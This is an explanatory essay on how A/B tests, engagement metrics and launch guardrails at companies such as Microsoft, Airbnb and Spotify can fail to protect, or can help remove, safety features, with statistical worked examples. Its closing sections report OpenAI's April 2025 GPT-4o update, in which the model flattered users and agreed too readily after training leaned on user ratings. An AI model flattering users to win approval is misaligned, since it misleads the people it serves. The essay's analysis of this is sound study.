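# How A/B testing and launch metrics affect safety features at AI companies

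## How companies use experiments to decide what to release

An A/B test is a randomised experiment in which a company gives some users a changed version of a product, leaves the others with the existing version, and compares how the two groups behave. Large internet companies run thousands of these tests a year and use the results to decide much of what they release. AI companies have adopted the practice for chatbots, where the change may be a new button or a new version of the model.

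These experiments matter for safety features, which are product choices that protect users or other people from harm, such as defaults, time limits, warnings and more cautious model behaviour. Companies commonly judge a change by engagement, or how much people use the product, measured by visits, time spent, messages sent or the share of users who return. Some safety features reduce engagement, so they can fail a test even when they protect people as intended.

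### From random assignment to the launch review

Suppose a team at a chat app wants to show users a reminder to take a break after an hour of continuous use. Before the test, the team writes down what it expects to happen and which metrics would show it. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation group, recommends computing the same core set of metrics for every test of a product, so that the team notices damage to something important even if nobody expected it.

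Software then assigns each user to a group, typically by running their account number through a scrambling function, which works like a coin toss but gives the same answer every time that user comes back. People in the control group see the app as it was, and people in the treatment group get the reminder. The team starts with a small share of users so that a serious fault reaches few people. Microsoft describes opening a change to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%, and checking the metrics at each step.

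The app logs what everyone does for a week or two. For each metric, the team then subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Users were assigned to the groups at random, and holidays, news events and rivals' launches affected both groups alike, so a gap too large to be luck most likely comes from the reminder. By convention, a gap counts as too large to be luck if one at least that big would turn up less than 5% of the time when the reminder did nothing.

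The last step is the launch review, where the team compares the results with its launch criteria, the conditions a change must meet before all users get it. The team can then ship the feature, revise and retest it, or drop it. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, describe a feature that was revised and retested at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A team wanted to let advertisers add extra links beneath their ads. The change had to raise revenue per user without hurting the main engagement metrics. The links raised revenue, but they also slowed the page and worsened the user metrics, probably because they took up more space. The team offset the space by showing fewer ads per search. The revised version raised annual revenue by tens of millions of dollars and left the user metrics roughly unchanged.

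### Success metrics, guardrails, power and holdouts

As the Bing case shows, one change often improves some metrics and worsens others, so companies have to decide beforehand how to weigh them. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) advise companies to choose an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), which is the metric or weighted mix of metrics that defines success in their experiments. A simple example is active days per user, the number of days during the test on which a person visited and did something. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against measures such as sessions per user, because using revenue alone would reward covering the page with ads.

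A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, even if it improves the success metric. For example, a company would not release a popular new feature that increased app crashes beyond that limit. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of a cruise ship whose crew experiments with the food and the lighting. They argue that passenger safety should weigh so heavily in those experiments that no improvement in the dining room could make up for a loss of it. Kohavi, Tang and Xu treat giving safety an enormous weight in the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) as equivalent to making it a guardrail.

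A test's ability to detect any of this depends on its statistical power, the chance that an experiment of a given size detects a real effect. Experimenters commonly plan for 80% power. Power differs between metrics, even within one test. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example in which 100,000 users over two weeks may be enough to detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another. The test would then probably miss a 2% fall in the second metric.

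Two weeks may also be too short for an effect to settle. People click on a new button because it is new, or avoid a new layout because they are used to the old one. To measure later effects, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who go without the change for months after everyone else has it. If the chat app gave its break reminder to 99% of users and withheld it from 1% for half a year, the team could see whether people started to ignore the reminder, or whether they kept using the app longer than people who never saw it.

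### What makes a metric fit to decide a launch

The textbook's chapter *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* sets out the usual requirements for a metric, which must be measurable within the experiment, sensitive enough to move when the product changes, and available in time to be useful. The company must also believe that improving the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) built from such metrics will lead it to meet its long-term goals. Profit fails this last requirement because a company can increase it within two weeks by raising prices, then lose its customers over the following year.

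Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, which draws on hundreds of thousands of tests, adds practical limits on which metrics a team can use. The share of people active each month is a standard measure of a product's health, but a team would have to run a test for months to use it. Surveying users about every change would annoy them, cost too much, and misrepresent the many people who never answer surveys. Interviews are impractical for large numbers of users. The guide recommends faster substitutes, such as days active per user.

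*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing checked whether a stand-in metric tracked what it was supposed to track. Staff assembled a collection of past experiments. For each one, a panel of analysts, together with the experiment's owner, judged whether the change had been good or bad for users, drawing on user studies and feedback as well as the numerical results. Dmitriev and Wu then counted how often each metric had moved by a statistically significant amount in the direction that matched the panel's judgment.

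Some of the results show that more use doesn't always mean a better product. Sessions per user agreed with the panel least often of the metrics compared, mainly because it barely changed in a short test. Many sites use it as a key metric, and it underlies the count of daily active users (DAU, the number of different people who use a product on a given day). Searches per user did change, but it matched the panel's verdicts better when a decrease was counted as an improvement. People stopped searching when they got good results and rephrased their searches when they didn't. Ad clicks also matched the verdicts better when a decrease was counted as an improvement. A search company that aimed for more searches would have been rewarding its engineers for making search worse. The number of messages people send to a chatbot may mislead in the same way, since a long conversation can mean that the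 chatbot gave a helpful answer or that it failed to give one.

Experimenters have known for years that engagement metrics can be misleading, and they have a method for detecting when they are. The method requires people to judge each experiment by hand, which Dmitriev and Wu call slow and expensive.

### Why rare and slow harms are hard to count

Metrics that track rare harms have low sensitivity. By a standard approximation, the smallest relative change that a test can detect with 80% power is about 4 × CV / √*n*, where *n* is the number of users in each group and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. With 100,000 users in each group, a test can detect a change of about 1.3% in something that half of all users do, which has a CV of 1. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has a CV of about 100, so its rate would have to more than double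 before the test could reliably detect the change. Detecting a 10% rise in that harm would take roughly 16 million users in each group.

Experimenters can partly solve this problem by analysing only the people whom a change could have affected. When Bing first tested a weather forecast on its results page, Microsoft found no significant effect, because most users in the test never searched for the weather and including them obscured the effect on those who did. Engineers solved this by having the software mark each search that qualified for a forecast, even in the control group, where the forecast wasn't shown. This method works when software can recognise the relevant moment, such as a search for tomorrow's weather. It is much harder to recognise that a person is sliding into a crisis over several weeks of conversation, and somebody must first decide to look for such cases.

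ChatGPT has enough users for a test of almost any size, so OpenAI was limited less by sample size than by what it measured. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that in early 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Without records of such harms, a company cannot factor them into its launch decisions.

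Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of users. Kohavi and Longbotham warn that a change can suit most users and fail badly for a few. They give the example of code that works in most web browsers but makes the site unusable in an old one. Similarly, a chatbot that most people find a little more pleasant but a few find dangerous would look like an improvement on average. Tests also miss slow harms because they end before those harms appear. A holdout helps detect them if the company logs the harm in question.

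A metric is also required to bear on the company's long-term goals. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu define organisational guardrails as metrics that protect the business. An injury to a user may eventually hurt the business through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust, but a team would struggle to show that connection from two weeks of data.

Engagement is easy to log and is a common guardrail metric. Microsoft explains that in a mature product, days active and sessions per user are hard to raise in a short test but can fall very easily, so they are poor measures of success but good warnings of harm. If people use a product less after a redesign, the redesign probably has a problem. But a break reminder is meant to make some people stop. Any resulting drop in engagement appears within days in a metric the company computes for every test, while the benefit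 may be a few prevented crises over several months, which the company may not measure. Reviewers who apply the usual rule will conclude that the feature made the product worse. Some companies, including Airbnb and Spotify, have turned guardrail limits into formal launch rules.

Safety and business metrics do not always conflict. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a Microsoft experiment, with 3.8 million users potentially affected, in which Bing blocked malicious software on people's computers from inserting extra ads into its pages. Users were better protected, and every key metric improved, including sessions per user and revenue. The harm was common and immediate, annoyed users, and took money from Microsoft. Few of the harms that worry critics of chatbots and social media have all of these properties. The cruise-ship example also leaves plenty of room for safety as a guardrail, but its software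 equivalent of passenger safety is crashes, which a program can log automatically the moment they happen.

### The case for deciding by experiment

Experimenters built this system because, without tests, product decisions tend to follow the "highest paid person's opinion", or HiPPO. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe how Greg Linden, an Amazon engineer, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a shopper's cart. A senior vice-president of marketing thought it would distract people from paying and forbade further work. Linden tested it anyway, and it won by so wide a margin that Amazon was losing a noticeable amount of money every day it stayed off the site. At Bing, a proposal for longer ad headlines sat in a backlog for more than six months because nobody thought it was promising. When a developer tried it, revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States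 alone.

Such wins are unusual, and the frequent failures are a stronger reason to test. Kohavi (2022) reports that 33% of experiments succeed at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search, even though skilled people chose the ideas and believed in them. Bing spent more than $25 million over about two years adding results from Facebook and Twitter, then gave up after repeated tests showed no significant effect.

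Low success rates also make apparent wins less trustworthy. Suppose 10 of every 100 ideas work. A test with 80% power detects 8 of them. Each of the other 90 has about a 2.5% chance of looking good by luck, which is half of the 5% threshold because the other half of the flukes look bad. That adds a little over 2 false wins, so about 22% of the apparent wins are false, which matches Kohavi's figure for companies with a 10% success rate. Bing's search-quality team guards against this by counting a gain towards its yearly target only after a repeat experiment.

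The argument also applies to safety features. Users may not read a warning, and a time limit may push teenagers to a different app. The designer's good intentions don't show whether a feature works. A company that skips the test is still experimenting on people. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that releasing a change to everyone at once is also an experiment, but a badly controlled one.

I would be a mistake, all the same, to read the success rates as a verdict on expertise in general.

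These experiments record how often an idea moved the metric its designers hoped to move, so they show that product teams predict users' behaviour poorly. They did not measure whether psychologists or safety researchers predict harm equally poorly.

### Usage metrics and experimentation at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a research laboratory and adopted this way of working late. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop money-making products and later became head of ChatGPT. In an interview with Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an unnamed audience measurement firm that it has since bought. The firm's measurements included how often people used ChatGPT, with figures ranging from hourly to monthly.

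Turley described the step as "controversial at the time". Until then, staff had judged their work by whether demonstrations impressed people, and Turley recalled colleagues asking why it would matter if anyone used what they built. This is one executive's recollection, but he had argued for the metrics and had little reason to invent the resistance.

After ChatGPT's sudden success, OpenAI hired thousands of people. Many came from technology giants whose products aim to hold users' attention, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and it influenced OpenAI's decision that month to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return "because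 that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is the standard reason for tracking return rates, and a well-known weakness is that people may also return to a product that is bad for them.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and lets engineers switch features on or off for chosen groups of users. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (OpenAI, 2025) gave no price. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported $1.1 billion, and Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*, added that OpenAI was paying entirely in stock and that Statsig had 150 employees.

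Raji, Statsig's founder and chief executive, had spent a decade leading consumer engineering at Meta. The new job put Raji in charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It also included "Integrity", the usual name at consumer technology companies for work against abuse. Raji was to report to Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Applications, who had come from Instacart earlier that year. OpenAI was already running A/B tests as a Statsig customer before the purchase, and it said in its announcement that the software was central to how it released products.

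OpenAI at first said that Statsig would keep serving outside customers. In May 2026 the analytics company Amplitude took over Statsig's brand and customers, while the team that built the software stayed at OpenAI, according to MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026). The head of Optimizely, a competing firm, said the deal showed that OpenAI had no interest in selling testing software to other businesses. Optimizely could benefit from describing the deal that way, but the division of assets is consistent with OpenAI mainly wanting the team for its own products.

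Teams using this kind of software choose their own measures of success. They can enter a measure of harm as a guardrail as easily as they can enter daily active users, and they can use the same switches to release a feature to more people or withdraw it within minutes. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, an undated job advertisement for the Statsig team, mentions releasing changes safely and rolling them back. It lists ChatGPT, Codex, model measurement, consumer monetisation and business subscriptions among the areas that rely on the platform, and describes the platform as becoming a company-wide standard.

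## What common launch rules do to a safety feature that lowers use

Airbnb and Spotify have published the rules they use to turn test results into launch decisions. Neither company wrote its rule for chatbots, but both rules are precise enough to show, with numbers, what would happen to a safety feature that makes people use a product less.

### Airbnb's three guardrails

Airbnb built its system to stop a team from launching a change that improves its own metrics but damages another team's. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a trade-press summary of a post by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three checks. They depend on a threshold, *t*, which Airbnb chooses for each metric it wants to protect.

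- The impact guardrail fails if the metric falls by more than *t* per cent.
- The power guardrail fails if the measurement is too imprecise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that luck introduces into the measured difference, must be below 0.8 × *t*.
- The "statistically significant negative" guardrail fails on any fall too large to be luck, however small it is. Airbnb can apply it to especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

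A change that fails goes to the affected teams and other stakeholders for review instead of being blocked automatically. The system flags about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stop about five of them.

The value of 0.8 is a compromise between precision and speed, since a stricter value would mean longer tests. At the largest standard error the rule allows, a change with no effect would still appear to lower the metric by more than *t* about 11% of the time, and the impact guardrail would miss a real fall of exactly *t* half the time. Airbnb can also raise *t*, which loosens the limit, for experiments that cover few users, so that they finish in a similar time to larger ones.

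### Spotify's four kinds of metric

Spotify's rule leaves less to discussion. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain that the company's software recommends shipping a change only if four conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric, which the team hoped to improve, rises significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. The data must show that the metric has not fallen by more than its non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening the rule tolerates.
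3. No success, guardrail or additional "deterioration" metric falls significantly.
4. No quality check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size.

Conditions 2 and 3 look alike but start from different assumptions. In a non-inferiority test, the team assumes the change has done unacceptable damage and needs enough data to reject that assumption. In a deterioration test, the team assumes the change has done no damage unless the data show otherwise. With very little data, a change will usually fail the non-inferiority test and pass the deterioration test.

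Each test can also give a wrong result by chance, and how Spotify corrects for this depends on the metric's role in the decision. A change needs only one success metric to rise, so each extra success metric gives a useless change another chance to look good. With five independent success metrics, each tested at the 5% level, a useless change would show at least one false improvement about 23% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the 5% among the success metrics.

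A change has to pass all its guardrails, so adding guardrails doesn't make a harmful change more likely to pass, and Spotify tests each one at the full 5% significance level. But a harmless change may fail one by chance. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change has a 0.8¹⁰ chance of passing all ten, or under 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the tolerated miss rate by *G* + 1, where *G* is the number of guardrails and the 1 stands for the success metrics as a group. With ten guardrails and a target of 80% power for the whole decision, each test needs about 98% power, which requires more than twice as many users as 80% power would.

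Deterioration and quality tests can only stop a launch, so each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Spotify divides a false-alarm allowance, α₋, among all of them. It also lowers the tolerated miss rate for the other tests from β/(*G* + 1) to (β − α₋)/((1 − α₋)(*G* + 1)), where β is the miss rate for the whole decision. If α₋ is 1%, this reduction is small.

In its glossary entry *guardrail metric*, Spotify calls the main risk of a guardrail a false negative, meaning a real regression that the test misses. That term fits a deterioration test, but in the paper's non-inferiority tests, wrongly clearing a harmful change is a false positive. The 5% significance level directly limits the probability of this error.

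For a safety feature that lowers use, condition 3 matters most. According to Spotify's own summary of the paper *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, every experiment includes certain critical business metrics as deterioration metrics. If one of them measures use, a significant fall in use leads to a recommendation not to ship, whatever else the change achieves. Spotify adds that the rule doesn't suit every decision, such as one where factors outside the experiment matter.

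### A break reminder under four launch rules

Suppose a chatbot company tests a reminder to take a break. The reminder cuts the share of users who return each day from 60.0% to 59.4%, a loss of one returning user in a hundred. It also cuts the share who have a conversation showing severe distress from 0.070% to 0.063%, or one fewer such user in every ten. These figures are invented, but the initial distress rate is close to OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

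Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the standard formula for how many users such a test needs. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). The standard error is σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the metric's standard deviation and *n* is the number of users in each group. Setting the true difference, *d*, equal to 2.8 standard errors gives *n* = 15.7σ²/*d*², which they round up to 16σ²/*d*². For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*).

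The loss of use therefore needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.006², or about 107,000 users per group. The fall in distress needs 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00007², or about 2.3 million. Suppose the company puts 200,000 users in each group, and the results happen to match the true effects exactly:

| Users per 200,000 | Without reminder | With reminder | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return each day | 120,000 | 118,800 | −1,200 | about 310 |
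| Show severe distress | 140 | 126 | −14 | about 17 |

The drop in use is about 3.9 times its standard error, far more than chance would explain. The drop in distress is only about 0.8 times its standard error, so the software reports no significant change. Whether the feature launches depends on the launch rule.

If use is the success metric, the company rejects the reminder, because use fell.

If use is a guardrail metric, the outcome depends on how large a fall the company tolerates. With a margin of one percentage point, the reminder passes the non-inferiority test, because the estimated range for the true fall is about 0.3 to 0.9 points. It would still fail Spotify's full rule, because the fall in use is statistically significant and no success metric has clearly improved. Under Airbnb's rule with a 2% threshold, the reminder would pass the impact and power guardrails. It would go to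 review only if the company had also put daily return on its list of sensitive metrics. Reviewers could then accept the loss, but the only evidence in the reminder's favor would be an inconclusive difference of 14 people.

Making harm a guardrail does little to help the reminder launch. The reminder passes because distress did not rise, but the company still needs an improvement in some success metric before launching it, and the reminder improves none. A harm guardrail does protect users from other changes, including a later decision to remove the reminder.

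A weighted sum, one form of overall evaluation criterion (OEC), puts both effects on a single scale. The reminder loses 1,200 returning users and prevents 14 cases of distress, so its score is positive if the company counts one case as heavily as 86 or more returning users. Many people would choose a much higher weight, but the weight multiplies the noise in the distress count as well as the benefit. At a weight of 10, the score is clearly negative. At a weight of 200, it is +1,600, with a standard error of about 3,400. No weight can make the score significantly positive in a test of this size, because the score can't be clearer than the distress count it depends on. Even the enormous weight on safety that Kohavi, Tang and Xu equate with a guardrail would make the score inconclusive.

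The company could stop requiring significance and launch whichever version has the higher score. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in the Netflix study *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, cite research showing that launching only when *p* < 0.05 generally fails to maximise a company's main metric. With a weight of 200, the reminder would launch under this looser rule, but if the company repeated the test many times, about a third of the tests would give a negative score. The company would also have to agree on the weight. Schultzberg and colleagues say that designing such a score takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that it rarely includes all the metrics that should not get worse.

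### Removing the reminder

Suppose the company releases the reminder anyway, perhaps because an executive insists, and a year later a different team tests removing it. The group without the reminder returns more often, at 60.0% against 59.4%, a gain as clear as the earlier loss. Severe distress rises from 126 people to 140, which is again not a statistically significant change. Because the removal improves the success metric and passes any harm guardrail that blocks only significant increases, the company ships it.

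Such guardrails are common. Chou and colleagues describe guardrails as permitting only launches that "do not show a decline" in the protected metric. A test can meet that condition because the metric held steady or because the test was too small to detect a decline. The removal test had about a 13% chance of detecting the rise in distress.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that a conventional significance test cannot provide evidence for the hypothesis of no effect, only against it. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, give an example from industry. In a test on MSN.com, Microsoft's news site, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was meaningful for that business but not statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so the team could not conclude that page views had stayed the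 same. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend at least 80% power on guardrail metrics as well as success metrics.

Medical researchers make the same mistake with drug side effects. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, a review of published trials, quotes the claim "No significant increase in adverse events" from a trial of 171 patients. In that trial, 16.7% of patients on the drug clopidogrel had at least one adverse event, against 21.8% on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of nearly 7. If the true difference were as large as the one observed, a trial of this size would have had a 13% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

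The same calculation for the removal test gives a range from 18 fewer distressed people to 46 more, or between a 14% fall and a 37% rise in severe distress. Readers of a launch report would get a very different impression from this range than from the phrase "no significant harm", though both would be accurate.

One removal does limited damage, but companies test continuously. Suppose the company has ten protective features, each with the same effects as the reminder, and removes them one after another. If each removal adds 0.007 percentage points, severe distress rises from 0.063% of users to 0.133%, more than double. On average, about one of the ten tests would detect harm, and there is about a one-in-three chance that none would. If one test does and the company keeps that feature but removes the other nine, the rate still doubles. Reviewers compare each new version only with the one just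 before it, so they don't see the total increase.

The chatbot company might also dismiss the one warning. With 200,000 users in each group, measured distress must rise by about 25% to be statistically significant, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate a true rise of 11%. If the company repeated the test to check the warning, as Bing does to check its gains, the second test would confirm the harm less than a quarter of the time, even with twice as many users.

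### When the argument fails

The argument depends on the benefit being modest. The number of users needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a test could detect a halving of severe distress with only about 91,000 users per group, fewer than are needed to detect the loss of use. The 200,000-user test would easily detect such a large benefit, and removing the reminder would fail a later team's harm guardrail. Even then, a company that used daily return as its only success metric would reject the reminder, as would one that followed Spotify's rule and included daily return among its deterioration metrics.

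A company with as many users as OpenAI could also run a larger test, although teams running many experiments at once compete for the same users. When a company has too little traffic for a test, Dmitriev and colleagues advise working out the smallest effect it could detect using all of that traffic. A company that did this for severe distress would at least know which harms its tests would probably miss.

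Rejecting the reminder after the smaller test may also be reasonable, because a reminder that irritated everyone and did nothing for distressed people could easily have produced the same results. It is harder to justify treating an equally uninformative result as evidence that the reminder is safe to remove.

### Better ways to measure harm

The example assumed a perfect count of distressed users. In practice, the company would count them with a classifier, a model that labels conversations and sometimes gets them wrong. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Real cases are so rare that about two-thirds of the users it flags would not be distressed. The reminder would cut the share of users flagged from 0.156% to 0.150%, so a 10% fall in distress would look like a 4% fall. Detecting it would take about 8 million users per group instead of 2.3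 million.

More users would solve that problem because the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both groups, but they would not help if its error rates differed between the groups. Such differences can severely distort the conclusion of a randomised experiment, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022). A break reminder could easily cause such a difference by shortening conversations. The classifier would then have less text to judge and might miss more real cases, which would look like a fall in distress.

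*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found a similar bias in LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. A check of the model's precision, meaning how often its "remote" labels were right, found no problem. But the model tended to miss better-paid remote jobs, so the analysis understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Farahat corrected the error with a blind audit of samples from both labelled groups. A distress classifier labels the outcome rather than the groups being compared, but the same kind of audit would help. Reviewers who didn't know which version a user had seen would read samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. This would be slow because, at the error rates assumed above, only about one unflagged user in 7,000 would be a missed case.

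It takes less work to repeat the analysis with a different classifier. *RAW* (2026), a study of how chatbots' refusals affect users, does this and calculates how much mislabelling it would take to reverse each result. A company could report the equivalent figure beside any harm metric in a launch review.

Pooling the tests addresses the shortage of cases. Together, the ten removal tests had 2 million users in each group, and the groups without the features had about 140 more distressed people. That difference is a little over twice the standard error, so a combined analysis would detect the harm about 60% of the time. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that the power of such an analysis depends on the number of harmful events, not the number of trials. Pooling a hundred small tests would therefore reveal little if they had only a handful of cases between them.

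The company would have to include every removal test, not just those that led to a launch. The launched removals are those whose tests showed no harm, partly by luck, so counting only them would make removals look safer than they are. Chou and colleagues solve a similar problem at Netflix, where they measured how much a launch rule had gained across 123 past tests in which the winning versions had won partly by luck. They split the users in each test, chose the winner from one part and measured its effect in the other. They estimated that a new rule would raise the total gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. A company could use the same method, which they applied to a business metric, to estimate how much harm its launch rule lets through.

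Pooling finds harm only after the company has launched the changes. To catch harm before launch, the company could require a non-inferiority test, in which a team removing a protection must show that distress has not risen by more than, say, 10%. The results of the 200,000-user test are consistent with a rise of up to 37%, so the removal would fail and the reminder would stay. If a removal did no harm, the test would need about 2.5 million users per group to have an 80% chance of passing, and more under Spotify's power correction if there were other guardrails. If the company required this of every experiment, even a test of a new button would need that many users, so the company would probably have to limit the requirement to changes that could plausibly affect safety.

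Airbnb's power guardrail would be a milder version of the same idea. With *t* set at 10% for severe distress, it would require a standard error below 8%. The standard error in the removal test is about 13%, so the removal would go to review only because the company had measured harm too imprecisely. With about half a million users per group, the test would satisfy the power guardrail, and the impact guardrail would then flag the 11% rise slightly more than half the time.

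A non-inferiority test is more likely to pass a harmful change when something makes the two groups more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a worse treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In a chatbot test, people who use both versions on different accounts would have the same effect.

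Small losses can also add up even when every test works as intended. Ten changes that each raise distress by 5% would all fall within a 10% margin, but together they would raise it by 63%. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. If a new drug may be slightly worse than the last one, and each approved drug becomes the standard for the next, treatment can get worse without this showing up in any trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the original evidence that the first drug beat a placebo. The chatbot company could likewise use a long holdout to track the distress rate with all ten protections in place, and compare every change with that rate.

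The result then depends on the size of the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published drug trials, regulators want companies to use the narrower of two margins, one that typically preserves at least half of the existing drug's benefit and one based on the smallest difference that is clinically acceptable. To show that a less annoying reminder kept at least half the benefit of the current one, the chatbot company would need about 8 million users per group. The study warns that drug companies may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials, and a chatbot company would have the same incentive. With a margin of 40%, the original 200,000-user test would have been enough to approve removing the reminder.

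## OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users in an A/B test had liked the update, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI explained the decision on May 2 in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries later added accounts from employees, some anonymous.

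OpenAI's metrics recorded how much users liked the new version but revealed little about sycophancy. Unlike in the invented break reminder example, testing the update on more users would not have helped.

### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers took a model already trained on a large body of data, trained it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applied reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

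For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

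Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the post-mortem, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in training for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described such feedback as a normal part of training, so the April change may have increased the influence of ratings rather than introduced it.

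A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can produce flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points below a candid one on the primary signal and three points above it on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the flattering answer ends up 1.5 points behind (0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × 3), and training discourages it. At 30% it is still half a point behind, but at 50% it is half a point ahead, and training encourages it. Starting from 10%, two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of ratings would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would lead training to encourage flattery. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each of the main changes in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

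### What OpenAI checked before the release

The post-mortem describes four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
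| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | High scores, but no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

Of these, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops a release whatever the other metrics show. These evaluations focused on people who try to misuse the model, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with everything could pass. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mostly to track progress.

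OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not become part of the deployment process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the test.

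### The decision to release HH

Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. The post-mortem doesn't give the number of users in the test or the size of any effect, and it refers to "usage patterns" rather than whether users came back each day.

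Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member told the reporters that HH seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning than the employees did. It said staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing of this update, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test. But if the employees are right, staff had identified a specific fault that violated the Model Spec, which is a much stronger reason to delay the update than a feeling that something was off.

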